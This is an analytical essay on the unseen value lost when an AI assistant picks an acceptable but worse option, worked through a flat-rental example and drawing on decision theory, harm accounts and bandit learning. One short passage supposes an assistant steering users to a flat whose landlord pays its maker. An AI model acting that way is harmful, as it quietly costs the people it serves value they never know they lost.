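# Invisible opportunity costs when an AI picks an acceptable but worse option

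## What is lost when an assistant picks a good but not the best option

An AI assistant that chooses on a person's behalf can misjudge what they care about and pick something they are happy enough with instead of something they would have liked better. The person may never discover the mistake, because the result is fine and nobody showed them the better option. The value they miss is an invisible opportunity cost. Doctors, investors and people buying Christmas presents faced versions of this problem long before AI assistants existed, and several of the ideas needed to describe it come from those areas.

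### Four flats

Suppose a person asks an assistant to find and rent them a flat. They care about two things, a short commute and quiet, and every flat has a score from 0 to 10 on each. The person's true weights are 0.3 for commute and 0.7 for quiet, so a flat is worth 0.3 times its commute score plus 0.7 times its quiet score. The assistant has these weights reversed, perhaps because the person complained about a slow train the week before.

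| Flat | Commute | Quiet | True value | Assistant's estimate | Value lost by choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 6.2 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7.8 | 6.2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |

The assistant picks flat A, which it rates as the best on the market. A is worth 6.2, and the person would accept anything worth 6 or more. A is also better than D, the flat worth 6 that they would have found searching alone. Someone who has never seen B has no other way to judge the choice, so they don't notice losing the 1.6 points by which B is better than A. They would have objected if the assistant had picked C.

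The principal is the person the AI acts for. The option set is everything open at the time of choice, here the four flats. The AI and the principal may see different parts of it; in this case the assistant sees all four flats, while the person sees A and could have found D. The acceptance threshold is the value below which the person rejects an outcome or complains, here 6, and any option at or above it is acceptable. Forgone value is the value to the principal of the best available option minus the value of the chosen one, here 7.8 − 6.2 = 1.6. A correction signal is anything the person says or does that gives the AI evidence of its mistake. A complaint about C would have been one, but contentment with A is not, because the assistant expected it.

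The mistake stays hidden because the threshold applies to the flat as a whole. If the person had insisted on a quiet score of at least 6, A would have failed with its 5 and the mistake would have been obvious at once. When a person lets a very short commute make up for some noise, the assistant can more easily make a mistake that goes unnoticed. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that draw up plans for a user, describes a setting called ReSHAPE in which acceptance likewise depends on a plan's overall utility rather than on each constraint separately. Most of the comparable settings it lists score only the plan or options that the agent delivers. ReSHAPE scores the whole range of plans that a revised request allows against the plans the user would accept, and also scores what a planner finds among them. In the flat example, a test that checked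 only whether the delivered flat was acceptable would pass A.

When an assistant misreads a person's priorities, the person loses nothing unless the error changes which option comes out on top. Let w be the weight on commute, which leaves 1 − w for quiet. Flat A is then worth 5 + 4w and flat B is worth 9 − 4w, so the two are level at w = 0.5. Suppose the true weight is 0.3, which makes B better by 1.6 points. An assistant that puts w at 0.45 still picks B and nothing is lost, but at 0.55 it picks A and the person loses the full 1.6 points. The size of a misreading is therefore a poor guide to the size of the loss, which depends on the gap between the two options in the person's true values.

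### Forgone value and opportunity cost

Economists mean something slightly different by opportunity cost. David Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry on the term, defines it as the value of the next-highest-valued alternative use of a resource. Someone who goes to the cinema instead of staying in with a book gives up the money spent and the pleasure of the book. On that definition every choice has an opportunity cost. Renting B means giving up A, so the opportunity cost of B is 6.2, even though B is the right flat. The opportunity cost of A is 7.8, the value of B. Forgone value is the amount by which the opportunity cost exceeds the value of the option chosen, or zero if it doesn't exceed it. It is zero for B and 1.6 for A.

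Decision theorists call this forgone value regret, even when nobody feels any, as with the person in flat A. They often measure it in hindsight, whereas here it depends on the options available when the assistant chose. If a nightclub opens under flat B the following year, B will turn out to be the worse flat, but picking A was still a mistake because B was the better option at the time.

Forgone value is the sum of search loss and selection loss. Search loss occurs when the AI never finds the better option, and equals the value of the best option available minus the value of the best one the AI found. Selection loss occurs when the AI finds the better option but ranks it too low, and equals the value of the best option found minus the value of the one chosen.

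In the flat example, the assistant had all four flats to choose from, so the whole 1.6-point loss is selection loss. It would be pure search loss if the assistant had the right weights but consulted only one letting site, which did not list B. The assistant would then rank A, D and C correctly and pick A. The person would end up in the same flat, just as content and still 1.6 points worse off than in B.

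Human agents also lose value by overlooking good options. In his 1991 shareholder letter, Warren Buffett writes that the family that owned H. H. Brown, an American maker of work shoes, hired a major investment bank to sell it. The bank did not think of Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, which turned out to be a keen buyer. Berkshire heard of the sale only because a friend of Buffett's played golf in Florida with a member of the family. Buffett reports that Berkshire made four major purchases from sellers represented by prominent investment banks, and that a bank contacted Berkshire in only one of them. He is not a neutral source, since he wants sellers to consider Berkshire. His count also omits sales Berkshire never heard about, where the loss would have stayed hidden.

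The benefit of fixing one part of the loss can depend on whether the other is fixed. Suppose there is a fifth flat, E, with a commute score of 4, a quiet score of 10, and a true value of 8.2. The assistant fails to find it and, with its weights still reversed, picks A as before. The forgone value is now 2.0, of which 0.4 is search loss (8.2 − 7.8) and 1.6 is selection loss (7.8 − 6.2). Improving only the search recovers none of this, because the assistant finds E but estimates its value at 5.8 and picks A again. Correcting only the weights to match what the person wants recovers 1.6, because the assistant then picks B.

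Misreading the user's priorities can also look like poor search. An assistant that wrongly believes the commute matters most may filter the listings by travel time before ranking them, so B never appears. This counts as search loss, although a better search tool would not have prevented it.

### Three ways to end up in flat A

The person ended up in flat A because the assistant honestly misread them, but a weak search or a conflict of interest could have led to the same result. If the landlord of A pays a fee to the company behind the assistant, and the assistant steers users there, the person loses the same 1.6 points and may be equally unaware of it. Conflicts of interest call for remedies such as disclosing the fee, which would not help when an assistant has simply misread the person. From here on, this report considers only unseen losses from honest misreading, and from weak search where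 the effect on the person is the same.

Medicine has the best-documented human precedent. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) presents the cases of two women who both have surgery for breast cancer on their doctor's advice. Linda, 58, turns out never to have had cancer, because somebody mixed up the biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry and Linda considers legal action. Susan, 78, has heart failure and did have cancer. After the operation, she talks to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan realises that she would have chosen the same had she considered her options more carefully, but she sees no point in reliving it and says nothing. Both women had an operation they did not need, but only the error in Linda's case led to any correction. Susan's doctor never heard about the other error, even though Susan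 had found out about the better option, which a person relying on an AI assistant may never do.

The same article reports that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer rate keeping their breast as a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Among patients considering chemotherapy, doctors believed 96% would rate living as long as possible as a top priority, and 59% did. These misreadings are large, though the arithmetic of the flats shows that a large misreading need not change the choice. Trials in which patients learned more about their options provide evidence that choices do change. In a Toronto trial of people with stable angina, 58% of those given a decision aid preferred surgery, compared with 75% of those without one. Some of that gap must reflect patients who had been badly informed themselves, so it doesn't measure doctors' misreading alone.

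Mulley and his co-authors want doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", an inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed. The "true" weights in the flat example also make most sense as this kind of inference, and are otherwise rather too convenient. Mulley and his co-authors also warn that doctors naturally tend to imagine that the right treatment is the one they specialise in, or the one their hospital delivers in high volume. A doctor who does this may be entirely sincere, and it is not always clear whether the recommendation comes from an honest misreading of the patient or serves another interest.

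Research on gift-giving offers a rough estimate of the value lost when a well-meaning chooser misjudges what someone wants. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, surveyed Yale undergraduates and estimated that holiday gift-giving destroys between 10 percent and a third of the value of the gifts. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, students named the smallest amount of cash they would take in place of each gift, leaving sentimental value aside, and Waldfogel divided that by what the giver had spent. The average was 83.9 percent. At that rate, a $50 gift is worth about $42 to the recipient, and the other $8 is lost value, since the giver could have given cash instead.

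Friends, parents and partners chose better gifts than aunts, uncles and grandparents, who probably see less of the recipient. One would expect this if the loss comes from misreading the recipient's tastes. The more distant relatives were also much more likely to give cash, which seems sensible when they don't know what the recipient wants. Leaving out sentimental value may overstate the loss, and economists have since disagreed about whether presents destroy value on balance. Still, the setting is very close to the flat, since the giver means well, the recipient says thank you, and some money is lost.

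### Errors of commission and omission

An error of commission is doing something one should not have done, while an error of omission is failing to do something one should have. Renting C would be an error of commission, since it leaves the person with a flat they would reject. Renting A is also an act, but there is nothing wrong with A by itself. It is an error of omission because the whole loss comes from not renting B.

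Errors of omission are harder to see. Buffett told shareholders that Berkshire's worst mistakes were typically of this kind, which spared him some embarrassment, but "their invisibility does not reduce their cost." He meant his failures to buy businesses that he understood and found attractive. In early 1988, for instance, he decided to buy 30 million shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae but bought only about 7 million. Errors of action can be invisible too, however. Susan's mastectomy was about as plain an act as a doctor can perform, and the error was still invisible.

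Research on automation uses "omission" and "commission" differently, to describe errors made by the human operator. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Linda Skitka defines an omission error as a person's failure to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

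In one experiment, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events. Half the students had an aid that prompted them, but it gave no prompt for six of the events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. The experimenters had told them that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, attributes both kinds of error to reliance on imperfect aids.

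In the flat case, unlike in Skitka's study, the assistant makes the omission and the person has no gauge to check. Skitka's students could have caught every missed event by watching their instruments. Another of her results does apply here. The students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. An aid can improve people's results overall and still make them worse in particular cases, much as the person in flat A is 0.2 points better off than in D but 1.6 worse off than in B.

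### An assistant that means well

An assistant can pick a worse option without having bad aims. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this intent alignment, for example in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021). The definition covers the assistant's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or be wrong about what its operator likes.

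Christiano gives the example of an assistant that goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. He counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what H wants in the sense philosophers call *de dicto*, meaning that it aims to do whatever H wants, even though it is mistaken about what that is. It is not trying to do what H wants in the *de re* sense, which would require it to be trying to get the particular thing H wants, oranges.

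The assistant renting a flat also fits the definition. It is trying to rent the flat that suits its principal best and believes that flat is A, but it is wrong by 1.6 points. Knowing more about the person would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one in this sense.

Christiano deliberately leaves such errors out of his definition of alignment. He thinks a broader definition would be defensible but would include many problems that are much less urgent and probably need quite different techniques. He is concerned with AI that works at cross purposes to people, and a noisy flat is a small matter by comparison. Critics have replied that some failures of competence, such as failing to understand human values well enough to protect them, may be just as urgent as failures of motive. Christiano also argues in *Corrigibility* (2017) that an AI disposed to keep people informed and accept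 correction would tend to have its errors fixed, though this requires somebody to notice them.

He does expect an aligned AI to try to find out what its operator wants. It should decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. He grants that it can also misjudge this and fail to ask when it should. The flat assistant could easily make this mistake, because it is sure that the commute counts for 0.7 and it scores A 1.6 points above B, so a question about noise would seem to waste the person's time.

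## When settling for less is an error, and when it is a harm

The person in flat A is 1.6 points worse off than they would be in B. That alone doesn't mean the assistant made an error or harmed them. People settle for less than the best all the time, often because finding something better would take more effort than it is worth.

### When it makes sense to stop looking

The economist Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing complex choices could do the calculations economic theory required. He proposed instead that a person sets an aspiration level, such as the threshold of 6 in the flat example, and takes the first option that reaches it. He later named this strategy satisficing.

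Simon imagines someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. He acknowledges that any sensible seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even though both are satisfactory. One of his answers is that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Another is that extra money may matter little once the price is high enough, so treating all satisfactory prices alike is a fair approximation. The second answer would be much less convincing if the choice were between an acceptable future for a civilisation and the best one.

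Further search is worthwhile only while its expected gain exceeds its cost. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, therefore places the stopping point where taking the best option found so far has a higher expected value than continuing. In the simplest case, each new option is an independent draw and earlier ones stay available. Let b be the value of the best option found, V the unknown value of the next one, and c the cost of looking at it. The searcher should stop when the expected gain, which is the expected value of max(V − b, 0), is below c.

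Suppose the person is searching alone and has found A. One in ten of the remaining flats is as good as B, and none of the others beats A. Another viewing has an expected gain of 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16 points. If it uses up an afternoon that the person values at 0.3 points, they should take A. If an assistant can check a listing at a loss of 0.01 points, it should keep searching and refuse any flat worth less than 7.7, because at 7.7 the expected gain from another check is also 0.1 × (7.8 − 7.7) = 0.01.

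When searching is easy, the threshold for accepting an option should be higher, but it still makes sense to have one. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) review six decades of research in *Satisficing* and report that when the searcher knows the odds, the best strategy is often to stop at the first option above a fixed level. When the odds are unknown, simple rules of this kind can outperform more complicated methods. Villiger suggests that people can learn roughly where to stop by sometimes searching longer to see whether they find anything better. An AI agent that takes the first acceptable offer when it could check the next one with almost no effort has a much weaker excuse than a person viewing flats on foot.

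Simon expected aspiration levels to rise when people found satisfactory options easily. Someone who delegates the search doesn't have that experience, so their aspiration level may stay where their own searching left it. The person in the example still judges the assistant's work against D, the flat they would have found alone.

The effort of searching can excuse search loss but not selection loss. The assistant in the original example had already found B, so it saved no effort by picking A. Villiger argues that it can be rational to choose from an AI's suggestions without looking further, but he assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from the data it has. An assistant that has the person's weights reversed does not meet that assumption.

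### Best on the evidence

Whether the assistant made an error depends on what it had reason to believe. The best choice on the available evidence can still be worse than another option open at the time. Villiger notes that rational choice allows for some ignorance and mistaken beliefs, since ordinary people could not otherwise meet the standard. An assistant that asked sensible questions, received misleading answers and picked A would have made a reasonable choice, but the person would still have lost 1.6 points.

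The assistant in the example had less evidence, only one complaint about a slow train. Suppose it began by thinking the person was equally likely to give a weight of 0.7 to commute or to quiet, and that people who give commute the higher weight are one and a half times as likely to complain about a slow train. After the complaint, it should think there is a 60% chance that commute matters more to this person. A then has an expected value of 7.16 and B has 6.84, so A is the better flat given the evidence.

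Even so, renting A straight away would be a mistake. There is a 40% chance that the person, if asked, would say they prefer B, and choosing B would then gain them 1.6 points. Asking is therefore worth 0.64 points on average, which usually outweighs the annoyance of being asked. The assistant's error would be to treat one complaint as conclusive and not ask. If the person had also mentioned that noise keeps them awake, A might not even have been the better flat on the evidence.

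### Three baselines

Whether A is a good or bad result depends on what we compare it with. The first possible baseline is D, the option the person would have found alone. The assistant's choice beats D by 0.2 points, or by more if we count the time it saved. This is the right baseline for deciding whether to use the assistant at all, but it is a low one for anyone who searches badly or has little time.

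The second baseline is what a competent, well-informed agent would have chosen. A good letting agent would probably have asked about noise and rented B, which makes A worse by 1.6. But if competent agents also tend to take a complaint about trains at face value, they would have rented A, and the assistant did no worse. This is the natural baseline for deciding whether the assistant fell short, though it requires some agreement on what competence involves. It also changes over time, because an assistant that checks a single letting site no longer looks competent once ordinary assistants check every site.

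The third baseline is the best option available, which gives the forgone value of 1.6. It matches the second baseline here only because a competent agent would have found the best flat. If we add flat E from the previous section, worth 8.2 but advertised only on a card in a shop window, a competent agent would still rent B. Nobody could reasonably blame the assistant for the extra 0.4 points the person loses by missing E.

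People can agree on the facts and still disagree about which baseline applies. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors do. It misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results the policy could have produced.

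### Failing to benefit and harming

The family and the hospital are arguing about harm, a word with legal consequences. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act. The most widely accepted philosophical definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it.

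This gives two answers about whether renting flat A harmed the person, depending on what would have happened otherwise. If the assistant had never acted, the person would have ended up in D, so renting A made them 0.2 points better off. But if another tenant had taken A an hour earlier, the assistant would have rented B, its second choice, and the person would have been 1.6 points better off than in A.

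The account also has trouble with omissions. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Ben Bradley describes Batman buying golf clubs for Robin and then keeping them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, whereas most people would say that Batman merely failed to benefit him. Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. In *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2019), Feit accepts the implication. He argues that such failures are preventive harms and that the contrary intuition can be explained away. On his view, the person in A has a good claim to have been harmed, although this alone does not settle how serious the wrong was.

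Two groups of computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for an AI to use. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. The harm is the expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual)), where U is the person's utility. Their definition roughly matches common sense in the golf club example. Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her own clubs, because the default is that she keeps them. If Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

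Beckers and colleagues define harm using a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it instead of some alternative caused the worse outcome. Their utilities run from 0 to 1, so A is worth 0.62 and B 0.78, but the comparison works equally well with the original scores.

| Default | Its value | Harm according to Richens and colleagues | Harm according to Beckers and colleagues |
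|---|---|---|---|
| What the person would have found alone (D) | 6.0 | None, and a benefit of 0.2 | None |
| What tenants like this one usually get | 6.5 | No answer until somebody names a default action | Yes |
| What a well-informed agent would have rented (B) | 7.8 | 1.6 | Yes |

Neither account specifies which default is right. Richens and colleagues leave it to whoever asks the question, and Beckers and colleagues think their definition should capture disagreement about it. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, proposes that only alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises should count. Presumably, B would then be relevant when the question is which flat to rent, and D when it is whether to use an assistant. *Some Acts Really Harm* argues against this sort of relativity and holds that moral theorists can keep calling some acts harmful without naming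 a comparison.

If the default is the person's own acceptance threshold, Beckers and colleagues' definition implies that an acceptable option can never be a harm, however much better the alternatives were. That default settles the matter too easily. The case for a higher one depends on what the assistant offered to do. An assistant that offers to find *a* flat resembles Alice with her own clubs. An assistant whose maker charges for finding the *best* flat for each tenant is closer to the clerk, at least if a competent search would have found B and a competent question would have shown that B was best.

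The verdict can also depend on which alternatives one counts. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is assumed to need 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a fence and injures him. If its only other option was to do nothing and crash more severely, it did not harm Bob in what they call the strict sense. But Bob says he would have swerved around the stationary car if warned. If he is right, counting a warning as an option makes his injury a strict harm. The same argument could arise if the assistant had never found B. Its developer might count only the flats it found, and then there was no better option and no harm under any default.

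The two groups disagree about options that would have fallen through. Suppose a rival would have outbid the assistant if it had applied for B, and the person would have ended up in D. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows some facts to stay fixed while the action changes. If we hold fixed that the rival did not bid, an application for B would have succeeded, so renting A can count as a harm, though not a strict one. Richens and colleagues object to this feature with the example of an officer who does not try to save a drowning soldier whom snipers would have killed anyway. Their own measure assigns zero harm to renting A if the default action is to apply for B, because A is better than D. That seems more sensible here, since the person never had a real chance of getting B.

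Harm also doesn't imply fault. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who harms a patient without making an error, by prescribing a suitable drug that sets off a very rare allergic reaction. Conversely, an assistant that ignores clear evidence about noise makes an error, but it does no harm if the default is D.

An AI built to avoid harm would not necessarily avoid the loss either. Richens and colleagues propose that an AI maximise the person's utility minus a penalty for expected harm. With D as the default, A and B both carry a penalty of zero, so the penalty doesn't steer the assistant towards B. In one of their examples, Alice has $80 in the stock market and her assistant finds a trade certain to add $10 to her return. Leaving her investment alone is the default action, so by their definition it causes no harm, even though Alice misses out on $10. Forgone value is a more useful measure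 of what someone has lost than harm is, because it doesn't depend on what they were entitled to expect.

### When neither option is better

A person forgoes value only if another option would have been better for them, which may not always be the case. Villiger discusses options that are "on a par", an idea he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either, because they offer different kinds of value. His example is someone deciding whether to become a physician or a philosopher. Other philosophers think some values cannot be compared at all, or that "better" is too vague to decide close cases.

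If A and B are on a par, the person did not lose 1.6 points when the assistant picked A, though the assistant may have done something else wrong. Villiger thinks that people can make one of two such options preferable by committing to it, and that an AI that mistakes the choice for an easy one takes that opportunity away. He also points out that it is hard to tell from behaviour which kind of choice someone faced. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, just as if they had always preferred it.

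The objection removes fewer cases than it might seem to, because B is better at any weight on commute below 0.5. If the most one can say is that the weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, B is better at every weight in that range, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. If the weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, B is better at some weights and worse at others, and there may be no fact about which flat is better.

Even if commute and quiet are incomparable and no weights apply, one flat can still be better than another. Simon allowed for incomparable features by giving each its own aspiration level, so that a job must be good enough on salary and good enough on climate. A flat that scores 9 on commute and 8 on quiet is still better than A, which scores 9 and 5. An assistant that gives both features some positive weight will rank the new flat higher, however badly it misreads the person, so it will pick A only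 if it never found the better flat. Strict incomparability would remove much of the selection loss, but the search loss would remain in cases like this one. So would the loss in the many ordinary cases where the same flight or insurance policy was available for less money.

Preferences that haven't formed yet are harder to handle. Simon remarks that people don't know how much they like cheese until they have eaten it, and a person who has always lived on a main road may not know what quiet is worth to them. Villiger argues that for some experiences, such as becoming a parent, nobody can work out the value in advance, and the experience may also change what the person cares about. In those cases, an estimate of forgone value would be little more than a guess. Choosing a flat is seldom like that, since most people can spend a night somewhere quiet and find out how much they value it.

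People may also come to like what an assistant chose for them. After a year in A, the person might care more about a short commute and sincerely say that A was the right flat. Villiger describes how a film recommender can appear more accurate by showing people similar films until they like them more. Judging the choice by the weights the person had at the time avoids crediting the assistant for such changes, but helps little if they had no settled weights then.

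## Why an acceptable result gives the AI nothing to learn from

An assistant that picks the worse flat this year could choose better next year if it learned of its mistake, but a tenant who is happy with flat A gives it no sign that it made one. A cleverer assistant couldn't work out what went wrong either, because the tenant's contentment doesn't show which flat they would have preferred.

### Two explanations for one contented tenant

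Suppose the assistant assumes that the person gives a weight of 0.7 either to commute or to quiet. After the complaint about the slow train, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of commute, which is the 60% chance worked out earlier. The assistant then rents A and the person accepts it.

By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of what happened if commute matters more, divided by its probability if quiet matters more. A is worth 7.8 to someone who cares more about the commute and 6.2 to someone who cares more about quiet. Both values clear the threshold of 6, so both people accept A for certain:

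new odds = 1.5 × (1 ÷ 1) = 1.5

The assistant knows no more than it did before, and that would still be true if the tenant stayed, contented, for another ten years. It also would have learned nothing about the weights by offering one of the other flats.

| Flat offered alone | Value if commute matters more | Value if quiet matters more | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.8 | 6.2 | Accepts either way |
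| B | 6.2 | 7.8 | Accepts either way |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | Rejects either way |
| D | 6.0 | 6.0 | Accepts either way |

A complaint about flat C would show that C was bad, but not why A is worse than B. The person would be content in either A or B, even though they would like B best.

The assistant would learn more from a more demanding person. With a threshold of 7, someone who cares more about quiet would reject A and someone who cares more about the commute would accept it, so a single answer would show which one matters more to the person. The same is true of any threshold above 6.2 and up to 7.8.

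Acceptance can even make the assistant more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose it doesn't know the person's threshold and thinks that any value between 5 and 7 is equally likely. Someone who cares more about the commute is still certain to accept A, but someone who cares more about quiet now has only a 60% chance of accepting it. When the person accepts, the odds that they care more about the commute rise from 1.5 to 2.5. The assistant has reasoned correctly, and such updates are right on average across all the people it might be serving, because those who reject A move the odds the other way. But this tenant cares more about quiet and still accepts A, because their threshold is 6, so the update makes the assistant's estimate of their preferences worse.

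Real people aren't perfectly consistent, and a response that the AI can't predict with certainty carries some information. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models a user who accepts or rejects changes that an AI proposes, for example to a piece of code or a design. The user is more likely to accept a change that improves the work a lot, and less likely to accept one that departs far from the current version, because large changes are hard to evaluate. The information in the response is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of acceptance, and also depends on other factors. That product is 0.25 when acceptance and rejection are equally likely and about 0.01 when the probability of acceptance is 99%.

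Zhu and his co-authors study what a response reveals about how hard the user finds it to evaluate proposals, but in their model the same factor applies to learning about preferences. By their formula, the most informative proposal in one example is one that the user would accept only about 17% of the time. Their results come from theory and simulated users, but they suggest that as an assistant gets better at choosing things people will accept, it learns less from each acceptance.

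### What a rating or a comparison would add

A rating carries more information than a yes. Suppose the person scores A, and the score equals A's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The average score is 7.8 if commute matters more and 6.2 if quiet does, a difference of 1.6. On average, each rating provides 1.6² ÷ (2 × 2²) = 0.32 nats of evidence for the truth. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms, so a typical rating multiplies the odds in favour of quiet by about 1.4.

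If the assistant starts out 20 to 1 in favour of commute, it has about 3.0 nats (the natural logarithm of 20) to overcome. It needs nine or ten independent ratings of separate choices to bring the odds back to even, and as many again to reach 20 to 1 in favour of quiet. An assistant that orders lunch could collect them in a fortnight, but one that rents flats might need most of the person's lifetime.

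The calculation also assumes that a 7 means the same thing to the person whichever flats they have seen. Suppose instead that they give a 9 to the best flat anyone has shown them. A is better than D whichever weights are right, so a person who has seen only those two gives A a 9 in either case. The expected ratings are then identical, and even a thousand ratings would give the assistant no information about the weights. An assistant that still assumed a fixed scale would mistake each 9 for evidence. Because 9 is closer to 7.8 than to 6.2, each one would multiply its odds in favour of commute by about 2.2.

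A smaller shift in the scale also slows learning a lot, because the information in each rating depends on the square of the difference between the expected ratings. If they differ by 0.4 instead of 1.6, the assistant needs about 150 ratings to move from odds of 20 to 1 back to even odds.

A side-by-side choice between A and B avoids the problem of scale. Someone who cares more about the commute picks A, and someone who cares more about quiet picks B. If people reliably pick the flat they value more, one choice is enough to tell which they care about more. If they pick the wrong flat a tenth of the time, each choice still multiplies the odds of the matching preference by 9, so two choices of B are enough to overturn odds of 20 to 1 that the person cares more about the commute.

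There is also experimental evidence for this. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI that had seen people's earlier choices with one that had their stated preferences. The first predicted people's later choices better, and as few as two earlier choices could be as useful as the stated preferences. The experiment concerned attitudes to risk, which may be easier to infer from a couple of choices than everything a person wants from a home.

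A comparison is informative only if the person made it. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The flat assistant looked at four flats and could easily make the same mistake. If it treats the person's acceptance as a choice of A over B, it will apply that factor of 9 to a comparison the person never made, and its odds in favour of commute will go from 1.5 to 13.5.

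Freedman and her co-authors tested such mistakes on simulated robots that learned what a human wanted from the routes the human took across a grid. The median loss was zero because a wrong belief often didn't change the robot's best route. The largest losses came when the human and the robot each considered routes that the other did not, and the best route was one the human had missed. Some of these losses were about ten times the largest loss in the most similar cases.

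### Learning only from the option chosen

In machine learning, a learner has bandit feedback if it observes the result of the option it chose and nothing about the others. The name comes from one-armed bandits, or slot machines, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't find out what the next one would have paid. The learner has to decide how often to give up a result it expects to be good to find out about another option. A greedy learner always takes the option that currently looks best.

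Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give the classic example of a greedy learner failing. Each option gives a reward of either 1 or 0, and the learner starts by trying each option once. If the best option gives 0 on that first try and another gives 1, the learner never tries the best option again.

Slivkins and his co-authors also work out when a greedy learner avoids getting stuck. Their answer depends on whether there is a decoy, which is a false picture of the world that gets the value of an inferior option exactly right but makes that option look like the best one. A learner that believes the decoy keeps choosing the inferior option, and every result fits what it believes. They prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner has some chance, possibly very small, of being stuck with it forever. If there is no decoy, almost any sensible learner eventually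 stops choosing inferior options.

The flat example can fall on either side of this line, depending on what the assistant observes. If it observed the exact value of A, it would see 6.2 and rule out the idea that commute matters more, which implies 7.8. If it observes only that the person accepted A, that idea is a decoy, because it makes A the best flat and correctly predicts everything the assistant observes.

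Greedy learning also makes some errors last longer than others. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Learners repeat what has worked and drop what hasn't, so they are biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones.

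Suppose an assistant orders someone's lunch every day. It knows that the usual café is worth 6 points. A new café is worth 8 on average, but the scores of individual meals vary with a standard deviation of 3. The assistant tries the new café once and from then on orders from whichever café has the higher average score. The first meal has about a 25% chance of scoring below 6, in which case the assistant never orders from the new café again. Bad luck after a good first meal can also pull the new café's average below 6, which raises the total chance of abandoning it to about 36%. The person then loses an average of 2 points per lunch and doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

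Now suppose the new café is worth only 4. There is again about a 25% chance that the first meal is misleading, this time by scoring above 6. But now the assistant keeps ordering from the new café, and the café's average score falls towards 4 until the assistant goes back to the old one, so the person has only a few poor lunches.

The lunch assistant at least receives scores. When an assistant is told only whether the person accepted the result, some overestimates also go uncorrected. The flat assistant estimates A at 7.8 when its true value is 6.2, and a year of living there doesn't correct this because both numbers are above the threshold of 6. The assistant would discover an overestimate only if the true value were below 6.

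The bias can arise even if the learner keeps trying an option after bad results. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner who tries an option twice, then ten more times if the average was positive but only once more if it was negative. The option's true value is zero and each result has a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14 and is negative about 59% of the time. This happens because ten more results dilute a good first impression more than one more result dilutes a bad one.

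Better reasoning helps only partly. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, who take proper account of how much evidence they have, hold beliefs that are correct on average. But if results and prior beliefs are normally distributed and learners collect more evidence when they start out optimistic, more than half of them end up rating the option below its expected value. A smaller number overrate it by enough to balance the average.

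Some evidence of the effect comes from outside the laboratory. *Hot Stove Effect*, an online summary of this research, cites Dittmar and Duchin's study of senior managers. Managers who had worked at firms that filed for bankruptcy or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. This fits the theory, but the managers may instead have learned something true about the risks of debt.

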